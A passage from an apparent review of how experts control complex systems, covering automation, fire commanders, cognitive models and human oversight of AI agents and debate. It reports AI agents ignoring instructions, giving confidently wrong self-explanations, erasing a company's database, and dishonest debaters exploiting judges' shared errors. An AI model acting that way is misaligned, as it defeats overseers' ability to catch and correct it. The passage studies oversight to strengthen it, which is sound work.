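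Flach and colleagues give the example of fast-food restaurants, many of which used floor cleaners containing enzymes that hot water inactivates. Of the employees who used these cleaners, 62% said they mixed them with warm or hot water. Dirty floors are more slippery, but slips have many possible causes, and each restaurant had too few to reveal a pattern, so the staff had little chance of learning from them. Researchers discovered the problem by accident while studying slip-resistant shoes.

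## Field studies of operators and of people overseeing AI

The restaurant staff mopped their floors at least once a day but had little chance of learning what worked. In other jobs, people become very good at controlling systems that are dangerous or complicated. Researchers can seldom run experiments on burning buildings or working power stations, so most of the evidence about these people comes from interviews and written records. This evidence is better at showing what experienced people do than how well their methods work.

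### Process operators and the ironies of automation

People who run an industrial plant by hand do much of their thinking in advance, according to *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who had studied such operators since the 1970s. They keep in mind their conclusions from the readings, such as what the process will do next and what they will do about it, rather than the raw readings. This understanding takes time to build, so operators may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant.

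They also learn when and how strongly to correct. An experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level quickly and smoothly, with very few adjustments. A beginner makes the output swing around the target, like the bather in the slow shower.

Bainbridge argues that automation takes away the practice that produces these abilities and then relies on them. An automatic controller runs the plant, while the operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, especially judging how strong corrections should be and when to make them, so an expert who has spent years watching may behave like a beginner on taking over. If the output starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the corrections are too strong. The operator also lacks the up-to-date picture of the plant that manual control would have provided. Takeovers happen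 mostly when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

Watching is also harder than it sounds. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

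An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the door seal of a cold store starts to leak. As the leak grows, the thermostat runs the cooling harder and keeps the temperature at 4°C. The thermometer shows no sign of trouble until the cooling is at full power and can no longer keep up. Someone controlling the store by hand would have noticed weeks earlier that it needed more and more cooling.

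The most serious irony is that operators must monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer does make better decisions, the operator can't check them one by one as they happen, and can at best judge whether they look acceptable overall.

She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of. She also suggested that machines should handle failures that develop within seconds, because no human can respond in time, and that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways instead of getting gradually worse. The plants that need human help least often may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice.

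The paper is a short argument with few measurements, so it doesn't show how quickly skills fade or how much damage this does. In one experiment it cites, by Ephrath, a system performed worse when the operator had a computer's help. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would have no experience of running plants manually, which was how the operators of her day had mostly learned.

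### Fire commanders

Fire commanders still do their work themselves. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. After each officer told the whole story, the interviewers went through it again to build a timeline. They identified 156 decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have done something else.

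| How the officer decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 (12%) |
| Had to invent an option | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |

The officers rarely thought they had chosen anything, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. The officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves. The officers made about 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

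Officers recalled a particular earlier incident in only three cases. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers seemed to have merged hundreds of fires into a general sense of what a typical one looks like.

Klein and colleagues called their account the *recognition-primed decision* model. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out its steps. The commander recognises the kind of situation, thinks of a plausible action and imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and moves on to another action only if that fails. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, except that experience determines which option comes to mind first. It avoids the enormous search that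 makes the best plan for a hidden, changing situation hard to compute.

Commanders also use recognition to notice when something is wrong. One officer led a crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed it. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. The officer didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

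The exact percentages are open to doubt. The officers described events from memory, usually from the past year but in four cases from more than five years earlier. Someone who considers and rejects an option in half a second may not remember doing so. The researchers also had to infer many of the answers, and did not formally test whether different people would classify the decisions in the same way. They did try to guard against hearing what they wanted, by first pressing each officer for a comparison of options and asking about other ways of deciding only when they couldn't get one.

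The interviews show how commanders decide, but they don't measure how often commanders are right. Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge the decisions, though they noticed errors of judgment in some incidents. Brehmer's experiments could measure accuracy because the forest simulation had a correct number of crews to compare people's choices with, but the participants were students.

The pumping-station fire is the most informative exception. It burned for almost a week, and none of the local firefighters had seen anything like it. Officers compared options for 8 of the 22 decisions (36%) according to the study's table, but about 59% according to its text, against 7% in the other incidents. We would expect this difference if recognition depends on having seen similar situations. However, the officers made many of these decisions in groups and over several hours, and people who have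 to agree with one another are likely to discuss alternatives even when the situation is familiar.

### Tuning a particle accelerator

A laboratory in California uses a particle accelerator to make extremely bright X-rays that scientists use to photograph molecules. Its operators set the beam's energy and pulse length to what each experiment requires, which is fairly straightforward, and then try to make the beam brighter. They can make 27 kinds of adjustment, in about 10²⁸ possible orders, and the best settings change as parts of the machine drift.

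*Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators aim for an acceptable beam brightness rather than the highest possible one. They decide what is acceptable based on past results, the machine's current configuration and the time available. To reach it, they use trial and error and reuse solutions that worked on similar problems.

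The researchers wanted to know how such methods change with experience. They used a program to search 14 years of the operators' written logs, about 350,000 entries, and pick out 2,088 entries about tuning, written by 67 operators. They counted how often two adjustments were mentioned in the same entry and treated this as the strength of the link between them.

Operators at every level of experience sorted the adjustments into nearly the same three groups: steering the beam, controlling its energy and compression, and everything else. Links between the groups were relatively stronger among more experienced operators. On average, they were 27% as strong as links within groups for operators in their first year, 31% for those with one to four years' experience, and 43% for those with more. The beginners' strongest link was between two adjustments to neighbouring equipment, while the experts'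 joined devices more than a mile apart, because changing the beam's compression at one affects how the beam enters the other.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that everyone breaks the task into manageable parts, and that experts know more about how the parts affect one another. The second conclusion has better support because it matches the physics of the machine. Operators might appear to group the parts alike partly because of the study's design. The program selected and labelled log entries by comparing them with a training article that experts had written for new operators, and experts also advised beginners on what to log. One of the three methods for finding groups found no strong ones.

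The study also measured operators' experience in years rather than by the brightness of their beams, so it can't show that operators who made more links between distant parts of the machine got better beams. Still, it would be surprising if knowing about these effects didn't help.

### Two conditions for trusting experience

Kahneman and Klein began from opposite positions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that people's intuitions go wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions were good. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

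1. The environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues. A building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. Public information about a company says almost nothing about whether its shares will rise, because the price already reflects it.
2. The person has had enough chance to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

They add that feeling sure is a poor substitute for either condition. People can't tell by introspection whether an idea comes from skill or a guess, and flimsy but consistent evidence makes them feel confident.

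The table applies the two conditions to the cases so far.

| Case | Are there reliable cues? | Is there practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander at a house fire | Yes | Yes, many fires, with results in minutes or hours |
| Commander at the pumping station | Probably | No, since nobody had fought such a fire |
| Operator running a plant by hand | Yes | Yes, throughout the shift |
| Operator watching an automated plant | Yes, unless the controller hides them | Very little |
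| Accelerator operator | Mostly, although the machine drifts | Yes, since the brightness responds to adjustments |

Automation in Bainbridge's plants therefore mainly destroys the second condition. The plant remains as regular as before, but the operator stops learning from it.

The same person can also meet the conditions for one judgment but not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical. A fire commander who sends too few crews finds out quickly, but one who sends too many sees the fire go out and gets no sign that fewer would have been enough. So there is good reason to trust an experienced commander's sense that a floor is unsafe, but less reason to trust their sense of how many crews a fire needs.

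Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

The two conditions also suggest when a machine should do the judging. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. They think formulas win when the cues are so weak that people use them inconsistently, or so reliable that people make mistakes only when their attention lapses. They agree that people should still supervise the formulas, but note that supervisors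 of a machine tend to become passive and less vigilant, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

### How developers oversee AI agents

Many software developers now supervise machines too. An AI *agent* such as Claude Code can plan a change to a program, write the code and run it with little help. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep such agents under control. Twelve of them used agents every day. They described four kinds of work:

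- *Control in advance.* Developers write standing instructions for the agent or list things it must never delete, though some just accept the default settings.
- *Planning together.* They go over the agent's plan before it starts, and split large tasks into small ones that they can test separately.
- *Watching the agent work.* They rarely do this. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed.
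- *Reviewing the result.* They talked about this the most. One developer read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The neat division into before, during and after comes partly from the interviewers, who asked about the work in that order, as they acknowledge.

Reviewing is laborious. Agents produce a lot of code, and developers understand it less well than code they have written themselves. One spent quite a while on a change as small as a font size. If the developer asks the agent to fix something, it may alter other parts of the program as well, so the developer has to review everything again. To cope, the developers used four rules of thumb:

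1. If the plan is good, the agent has done what the plan says.
2. If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
3. A quick look at the code or the agent's summary will reveal any problem.
4. In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

One developer who followed the last rule checked that every line "looked legit" before releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

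Splitting up the tasks resembles what Brehmer's students did when they moved their fire crews before a fire started. Both change the problem so that a rough judgment is good enough. A developer who asks for one small function, with a known input and output, needs to understand much less to check it than one who asks for a whole application. Splitting up the tasks may also explain why the developers watched the agents so little, since a small task finishes quickly.

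The sample limits how far these findings apply. The researchers worked for Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The participants had generous budgets and plenty of experience, and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues also did not measure how many errors the developers missed, and could hardly have done so through interviews, since people can't report errors they never noticed.

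*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists looked for mistakes in an AI system's grading of students' answers. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, 41 for each of two exercises, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the answers one at a time, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out what the AI was bad at and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Like the developers' accounts, these preferences don't measure accuracy. An overseer who looks only where the AI is known to be weak will miss new kinds of mistakes.

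By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, overseers of AI are in a worse position than fire commanders, because agents behave less regularly than fires. One developer said that an agent sometimes follows its instructions and sometimes does something else. Another found that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about a tenth of the time, and that the wrong ones sounded as confident as the right ones. Developers do learn something, and one described a growing sense of what an agent nearly always gets right. But their feedback is incomplete, because the errors they miss may surface months later in someone else's work, or never.

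These programmers' ability to judge code comes mostly from writing it. Thirteen of the 17 had programmed for at least seven years, so they learned before agents could write code for them. They are in the same position as the operators Bainbridge described, who monitored automated plants with skills they had acquired by running plants manually.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI weakens the abilities it requires. Agents keep asking for permission to continue, and users who repeatedly approve these requests stop reading them. People who hand hard thinking to AI also get less practice at it. Mitchell and colleagues want AI developers to add pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate overseers and help them maintain their skills.

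Older research on automation strongly supports the first part of this argument. The evidence that using AI erodes skill is newer and less direct. One study the paper cites found weaker connections between brain regions in people who used AI to write essays, but this doesn't show that developers catch fewer bugs each year. The paper also doesn't independently confirm the interviews, because Passi helped write both and much of what the paper reports about developers comes from the interviews.

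### What frameworks and the law expect

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a general framework for overseeing AI in high-risk uses. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguish three increasingly demanding goals.

The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the AI fails. The person has to know what is going on, but the developers rarely watched their agents and often didn't know. When an agent went astray, some developers did something easier, which was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Bainbridge had recommended shutting a process down whenever that is simple and cheap, as it usually is for unfinished code. Restarting doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as erasing a company's database, as one agent did.

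The next goal is *error detection*, which means recognising bad output and deciding whether to override it. Most of the developers' reviewing was for this, but they often checked something other than the output itself, such as the plan or the test results. Bainbridge expected something like this, since a person who can't follow every decision can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

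The most demanding is *synergy*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This requires the person to correct the AI when it is wrong without overriding it when it is right. Ephrath's operators did worse with a computer's help, which shows that such help doesn't guarantee synergy.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In a hospital where AI reads brain scans, one radiologist might correct today's report while someone else looks for trends across thousands of reports and has the system retrained if its performance is declining. A third layer checks that everyone follows the rules. The second layer could supply the feedback that individual overseers lack. For example, a software company could trace each serious fault to the change that caused it and see which checks that change had passed. A single developer has too few faults to learn much from,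 just as each restaurant had too few slips.

Faas and colleagues also draw on earlier work by Sterz and others for requirements that apply to the individual overseer. Effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own actions (they are not exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. The developers clearly had the power to intervene, but their knowledge was patchy. The graders' frustration suggests that overseers can also lose motivation.

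Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene, override the system or disregard its output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026).

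The duty concerns overseers' abilities, but an overseer can have all these abilities and still miss most errors. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. For example, a hospital could give a radiologist the training, the authority and a button to reject the AI's report, but only 15 seconds to review each scan.

### Sensible economy or untested habit

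Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the developers' rules of thumb as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to follow in full. They disagreed at first, with one seeing the rules as risky shortcuts and another as ways of coping, and settled the question by going back to the interviews to see why the developers used them. But the developers' reasons for using the rules don't show whether the rules work.

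The case for economy is that careful review isn't always worth the time. Let p be the chance that a piece of code contains a serious error, q the chance that careful reading would find it, L the cost of missing it, and c the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if

p · q · L > c

Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a serious error, reading a change takes an hour and finds half of these errors, and each error that gets through adds 100 hours of work. Each hour of reading then saves 2.5 hours on average. For a prototype, where an error might add only two hours, an hour of reading saves three minutes. The developers varied their effort in roughly this way, and were strict with code that had to fit into a large existing system but relaxed about demonstrations.

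The same calculation shows that, before relying on tests, they would need to know what share of serious errors the tests catch. If the tests catch 80%, only about 1% of the changes that pass contain a serious error. Reading those changes would save about half an hour per hour spent, so it makes sense to trust the tests. If the tests catch only 20%, about 4% of the passing changes contain a serious error, and reading them saves two hours per hour spent. A developer who accepted 50 passing changes without reading them would let through an average of half an error in the first case and two in the second. When many of these errors take months to appear, it is hard to tell from experience which case applies.

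A fire commander deciding whether to send a spare crew needs such numbers less, because the right decision is the same over a wide range of probabilities. In the test example, the right decision depends on a number nobody has measured.

Several developers recognised that the rule was only as reliable as the tests, and one said that people must take full responsibility for them. But developers often had the agent write the tests too. An agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and those tests will pass. Agreement between two agents has a similar weakness. Two agents that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

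In the restaurant floor study, a good habit became a bad one when the company changed the cleaner. Flach and colleagues report that 98% of the staff who used ordinary detergent mopped with hot water, which was correct for that detergent. The researchers who studied the floors recommended a tap that supplies only cold water, so that staff would use the right temperature for the new cleaner even if they still believed in hot water. Developers can be misled by a similar habit, because they learned what good code looks like from code that people had written. In that code, tidy work and a clear explanation usually mean that the programmer understood the problem. An AI system can produce both without that understanding, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people mistook a fluent style or the presence of citations for accuracy.

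Each reading is probably true of some of the rules. Reviewing prototypes lightly is sensible under almost any assumptions. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the hardest rule to defend, because developers then check less where they are least able to notice a mistake. Whether the rule about tests is sensible depends on the tests.

Interviews can't settle this, because they don't measure how many errors each rule lets through or whether the same people would have caught more by spending the time differently. An experiment could plant known errors in an agent's work, assign developers to different rules, and count the errors they miss and the hours they spend. Repeating it with the same people a year later would show whether their skill is fading. Planting errors in everyday work would be riskier. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert,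 because they would stop trusting it.

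## Models of the person in control

An experiment with planted errors would show how many faults developers miss under one rule and on one kind of task. Predicting what they would do with a different display, or after a year without writing code, requires a model of the person. Engineers have had one such model, the crossover model, for decades. It works because trained operators of a fast machine come to behave in much the same way. People who run slower systems vary more, and psychologists have built several kinds of model to describe them.

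Holt and Osman sort these models into four families.

| Family | What the simulated person relies on | What the model needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based learning | Memories of similar situations and how they turned out | Situations that recur, with direct feedback | Has no picture of causes |
| Heuristics | A few simple rules, sometimes with learning about which one works | Rules that suit the task | Modellers must find new rules for each task |
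| Detailed knowledge | A mental picture of the system, and ways of reasoning about it | A lot of knowledge about the task | Complicated and hard to reuse |
| Causal learning | Beliefs about what affects what, revised after each observation | A system simple enough for its causes to show | Nobody had applied it directly to control by 2017 |

Sterman's ordering rule for the beer game belongs to the second family. Yuichiro Anzai built an early model of the third family in 1984 from what people said while they steered a simulated ship that responded after a long delay. The model roughly reproduced how beginners become experts. Another model in that family explores a small system of linear equations, builds a representation of it and uses that to calculate the right inputs. It can simulate people who know different amounts about the system, which is hard to do with a model made only of memories.

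### Instance-based learning step by step

An instance is a memory of a situation, an action and how well the action turned out. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) sets out the calculations that turn these memories into a decision.

The model first gives each instance a strength, A, which represents how easily it comes to mind:

A = ln(Σ age^(−d)) + α·S + noise

The sum covers every occasion when the person had this experience, and "age" is the number of turns since each one. d sets how fast memories fade. S measures how similar the remembered situation is to the present one (usually zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise), and α sets how much a mismatch matters. The noise makes the same person choose differently on different days.

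The strengths determine the probability of recalling each instance:

P(i) = e^(A(i)/τ) / Σ e^(A(j)/τ)

A small τ means that the strongest memory nearly always wins. The model then values each action by averaging its remembered outcomes, x, weighted by these probabilities:

V = Σ P(i)·x(i)

This is the *blended value*. The simulated person takes the action with the highest one, and the result becomes a new memory.

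Take a manager in the sugar factory whose output is 6,000 tons and whose target is 9,000. Hiring 800 workers succeeds two times in three, depending on the noise. Suppose the manager did this from the same output on turns 2 and 6, which were hits, and on turn 9, which was a miss. It is now turn 10. Let d be 0.5, count a hit as 1 and a miss as 0, and leave out the noise in memory. The strengths are

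hit: ln(8^(−0.5) + 4^(−0.5)) = −0.16

miss: ln(1^(−0.5)) = 0

so the single recent miss is slightly stronger than the two older hits. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) gives a default for τ of about 0.71. With that value, the probability of recalling a hit is 44%, and the blended value is 0.44, although the action really succeeds 67% of the time. If the manager does other things until turn 14, the value rises to about 0.63 without any new evidence, because the miss is no longer so fresh.

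A memory from a slightly different situation is less likely to be recalled. If the mismatch lowers its strength by 1, the odds of recalling it instead of an exact match fall to about a quarter. According to the theory, people use a heuristic when no memory is similar enough.

Holt and Osman regard these models as among the most successful for dynamic tasks. One model of how people control the sugar factory has only two rules for using its memories, and it closely fits what people do. It also explains how people could control the factory without being able to describe how it works, since the memories contain no equation.

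Delay is harder to handle because, if the result arrives after ten decisions, the model has to divide the credit among them. Nguyen and colleagues include ways of doing this, so the approach can now be used when feedback is late, but the modeller has to choose one. Players of the beer game face the same problem when 39 cases arrive and they have to work out which of their orders was the mistake.

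In *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, Gonzalez (2025) lists applications of the theory ranging from simple two-way choices to supply chains, search and rescue, and cyber defence. She says the theory has little or nothing to do with motivation and emotion. A rival theory called PSI includes both, and researchers have compared 30 of its simulated agents with 30 people trying to survive on an imaginary island. Gonzalez objects that nobody has stated PSI precisely enough to turn it into a general algorithm. She helped create the theory she prefers, but its equations are published and anyone can test them.

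The approach is also linked to the fire commanders through Klein's account of recognition. *Convergence and Constraints* compares two independently developed models of a stock-control task. One started from Klein's account, and the other from ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory, perception and action. Both ended up learning from instances, and both needed the same breakthrough before they performed acceptably, but neither reached human-like performance.

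### Learning which rule to use

Fum and Stocco explained the sugar factory without memories of particular turns. Their simulated manager knows five kinds of simple rule:

1. Pick a workforce at random.
2. Repeat the last choice.
3. Repeat the last choice if it was a hit.
4. Pick a number next to the target, such as 8 or 10 for a target of 9.
5. If output was too low, move the workforce halfway to its upper limit, and if it was too high, halfway to its lower limit.

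Each rule has a usefulness of

U = P·G − C

where P is the share of past attempts in which the rule succeeded, G is the value of reaching the goal, and C is the cost of using the rule. The manager usually picks the rule with the highest U, with some random variation. With a target of 3,000 tons, the simulated managers repeated their last choice 29% of the time in the first block and 42% in the second, and chose at random less often.

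The model readily explains Berry's finding that watching someone else run the factory doesn't help. A spectator never uses a rule, so never finds out how often it succeeds.

Fum and Stocco tested what happens when the target changes between blocks. The table shows the average number of hits.

| Target in each block | People, first block | Model, first block | People, second block | Model, second block |
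|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000, then 3,000 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| 9,000, then 9,000 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| 3,000, then 9,000 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 9,000, then 3,000 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 12.8 | 12.1 |

People who switched targets did almost as well in the second block as people who had practised on that target from the start. The model matches this result without any fitting, because a rule such as "repeat a hit" works for either target. Fum and Stocco argue that instance models can't explain this result, because memories of how to reach 3,000 tons don't help someone who needs to reach 9,000.

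That argument holds if an instance records only a hit or a miss. But if an instance records the actual output, a beginner's many misses are also memories of how to reach other targets, and some of them should help after the switch.

Fum and Stocco ran a stricter test in a second experiment, deriving the prediction first. They gave 93 students a target of 6,000 tons. They told one group to hit it exactly and the other to stay between 5,000 and 7,000, then scored everyone by the looser standard. The model predicted that the group given the range would do better, because more of its good choices would count as successes and so reinforce the rules behind them. In the second block, that group averaged 10.0 hits, against 7.7 for the group given the exact target. Instance models made no clear prediction, because the looser standard gives people more successes to remember, but repeating a remembered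 success then works only about 60% of the time, compared with 78% under the strict standard.

Holt and Osman report the opposite result for a radar task, where a strategy model fitted people about as well as an instance model but carried over less well to changed conditions. *Comparison of Instance and Strategy Models in ACT-R* describes how the two differ on such a task. The strategy model starts with a ready-made set of strategies and learns which succeeds, while the instance model starts with no experience. Neither kind of model is better in general. Rules should carry over when the new conditions reward the same rules, and memories when the same situations come up again.

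Models of strategy choice can also describe how people handle larger tasks. De Obeso Orendain and Wood, in *Cognitive Modeling of Strategies in Dynamic Tasks*, modelled people fighting the same simulated forest fire 16 times, in a different game from Brehmer's. Players could drop water or clear a strip of forest to stop the fire. They cleared a strip in 65% of their attempts, and the model did so in 66%. The match was worse for rarer strategies. People relied on putting out the fiercest nearby fires in 2% of attempts, while the model did so in 11%.

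How well the model learned depended heavily on how it was rewarded. It learned poorly from a single reward at the end of a fire, because by then it had taken hundreds of small steps and only the latest ones got credit. It did better with a small reward or penalty after each command. The researchers tried several reward schemes and kept the most successful, which is a reason for caution about the model's good fit. *An account of cognitive flexibility and inflexibility for a complex dynamic task* (2012), by the same researchers, uses a similar model to explain why some kinds of training leave people stuck with one strategy when conditions change.

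### Counting the cost of thinking

None of these models explains why people use the rules they do. *Resource-rational* models try to, by assuming that people make the best use of limited time and attention. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, describe the person as choosing the method h with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking

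among the methods a brain can carry out. A slightly worse decision can therefore be the better choice if it saves enough effort.

They tested the idea with a simulated farm on an alien planet. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measures close to their targets by adjusting inputs such as nutrients and pesticides. The screen showed every link between the variables and how strong it was. The score combined the final distance from the targets with a small penalty for inputs, so lower was better. The problem is formally easy because the system is linear and the score is quadratic, so a standard method can compute the best inputs.

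The median score was 116.0 for the 111 people in the analysis and 4.7 for the best method. Doing nothing scored about 515, so a typical participant closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between doing nothing and using the best method.

The researchers then fitted seven models to each person's choices. One assumed that the person planned perfectly, another that they looked only one round ahead, and a third that they planned ahead but ignored some of the links. Two more assumed that the person looked only one round ahead and also ignored some links. The last two were simple baselines, one with partly random choices and one with no action at all.

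| Model | Estimated share of people it describes best |
|---|---|
| Looks one round ahead | 36% |
| Ignores some links | 27% |
| Both limits (two versions) | 29% |
| Perfect planning | 1% |
| Baselines | 7% |

Two predictions about behaviour came true. People typically changed two inputs per round, while the best method changed four, and the size of people's changes varied much more from round to round than the best method's did.

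The failed prediction is the most relevant to what people find hard. The researchers picked ten starting situations in which a model with both limits did nearly as well as the best method, and expected people to find these easier. The model predicted median scores of 138 in these situations and 170 in the others, but people scored 117 and 116. So a model can describe how people act in a task without predicting which versions of it they will find hard.

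Critics of resource rationality object that almost any behaviour looks like the best use of limited resources if the modeller can choose how heavily to penalise thinking. Prystawski and colleagues did fit the penalty for attention to each participant. The failed prediction shows that the approach is testable, but the penalty would be more convincing if someone measured it separately, for example by testing how performance changes when people have more time.

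Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, apply similar reasoning to how people plan when they can't consider every possible future. *More Than Irrational* (2025) gives such a model to an AI assistant. The assistant watches a person act and estimates both their lasting mental limits and their current beliefs. It maintains many guesses about the person and favours those that predict the next action well. It also accounts for the burden of its own advice, so its best choice may be to say nothing.

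### The noisy-rational overseer

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mostly use a simpler model. The noisy-rational chooser picks option a with probability

P(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / Σ e^(β·U(b))

where U(a) is how good the option really is for the person, the sum runs over all the options, and β says how reliably the person picks better ones. If β is zero, every choice is a guess. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, the person picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

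The formula comes from psychology and economics. In alignment, AI systems use it in reverse, to infer what people value from what they choose. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems this way by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

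The model allows for many mistakes, but only random ones. Suppose 80% of reviewers prefer a tidy program with a hidden fault to a correct but untidy one. With β equal to 1, the AI system concludes that the faulty program is better by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units. Asking ten thousand more reviewers would make the system more certain of this wrong conclusion.

The formula itself does not cause the problem. *AIBL* (2026) uses a formula of the same form in an instance-based model, with blended values in place of U. The simulated person then picks what has seemed good in their experience, which may differ from what is actually good.

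### The judge in a debate

A second model of the overseer comes from complexity theory. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate a question in front of a human judge. They modelled the judge as a reliable computer limited to polynomial time. This judge can settle any question in NP using a single adviser's written argument. If two debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which is thought to include much harder problems.

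An opponent can help a judge test a claim that the judge has no time to check alone. Suppose a debater claims that a list of 1,000 numbers adds up to 52,417. The judge can require the debater to state the total of each half, and check that the two totals add up to 52,417. If they do but the claim is false, at least one of them must be false too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds only one number is left. The judge has done ten additions and looked at one entry in the list.

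In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was a program that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels, but this isn't evidence about human judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people to judge answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. They got 88% right after a debate between AI systems that could quote the text, against 60% without help. People are good at checking quotations, so this task is a favourable case for debate.

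In a long argument, a dishonest debater may also break a false claim into so many plausible steps that nobody, including the honest opponent, can find the false one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one AI system breaks the claim down and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing than the dishonest one, provided the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The result concerns the debaters' limits and still relies on sound human judgments at the end.

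Random slips by the judge do limited damage. A judge with a 98% chance of getting each step right will get ten steps in a row right about 82% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent judges at each step raises this to about 99%. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share, and a debater trained to win has a strong incentive to look for them.

People often make the same mistakes. When MIT students were asked when the department store was emptiest, they gave the most common wrong answer almost as often as the right one, so a vote among hundreds of such judges would be nearly a tie. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues outlined the case a developer would have to make before relying on debate, which includes showing that the AI system's job can tolerate some errors.

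### Is checking easier than doing?

In both models, the overseer judges work that an AI system has done, which makes sense only if judging the work is easier than doing it. The standard argument that judging is easier comes from complexity theory, where solutions to problems in NP are quick to check even when they seem slow to find.

Jensen's island supports the argument well. A person can check the proposal of 900 rabbits and 50 foxes by calculating that 1,800 rabbits are born and 1,800 eaten each year, and that 10 foxes are born and 10 die. Most of the students who failed to find these numbers could surely have checked them if someone had shown them how. But few control problems have an answer that is so easy to check.

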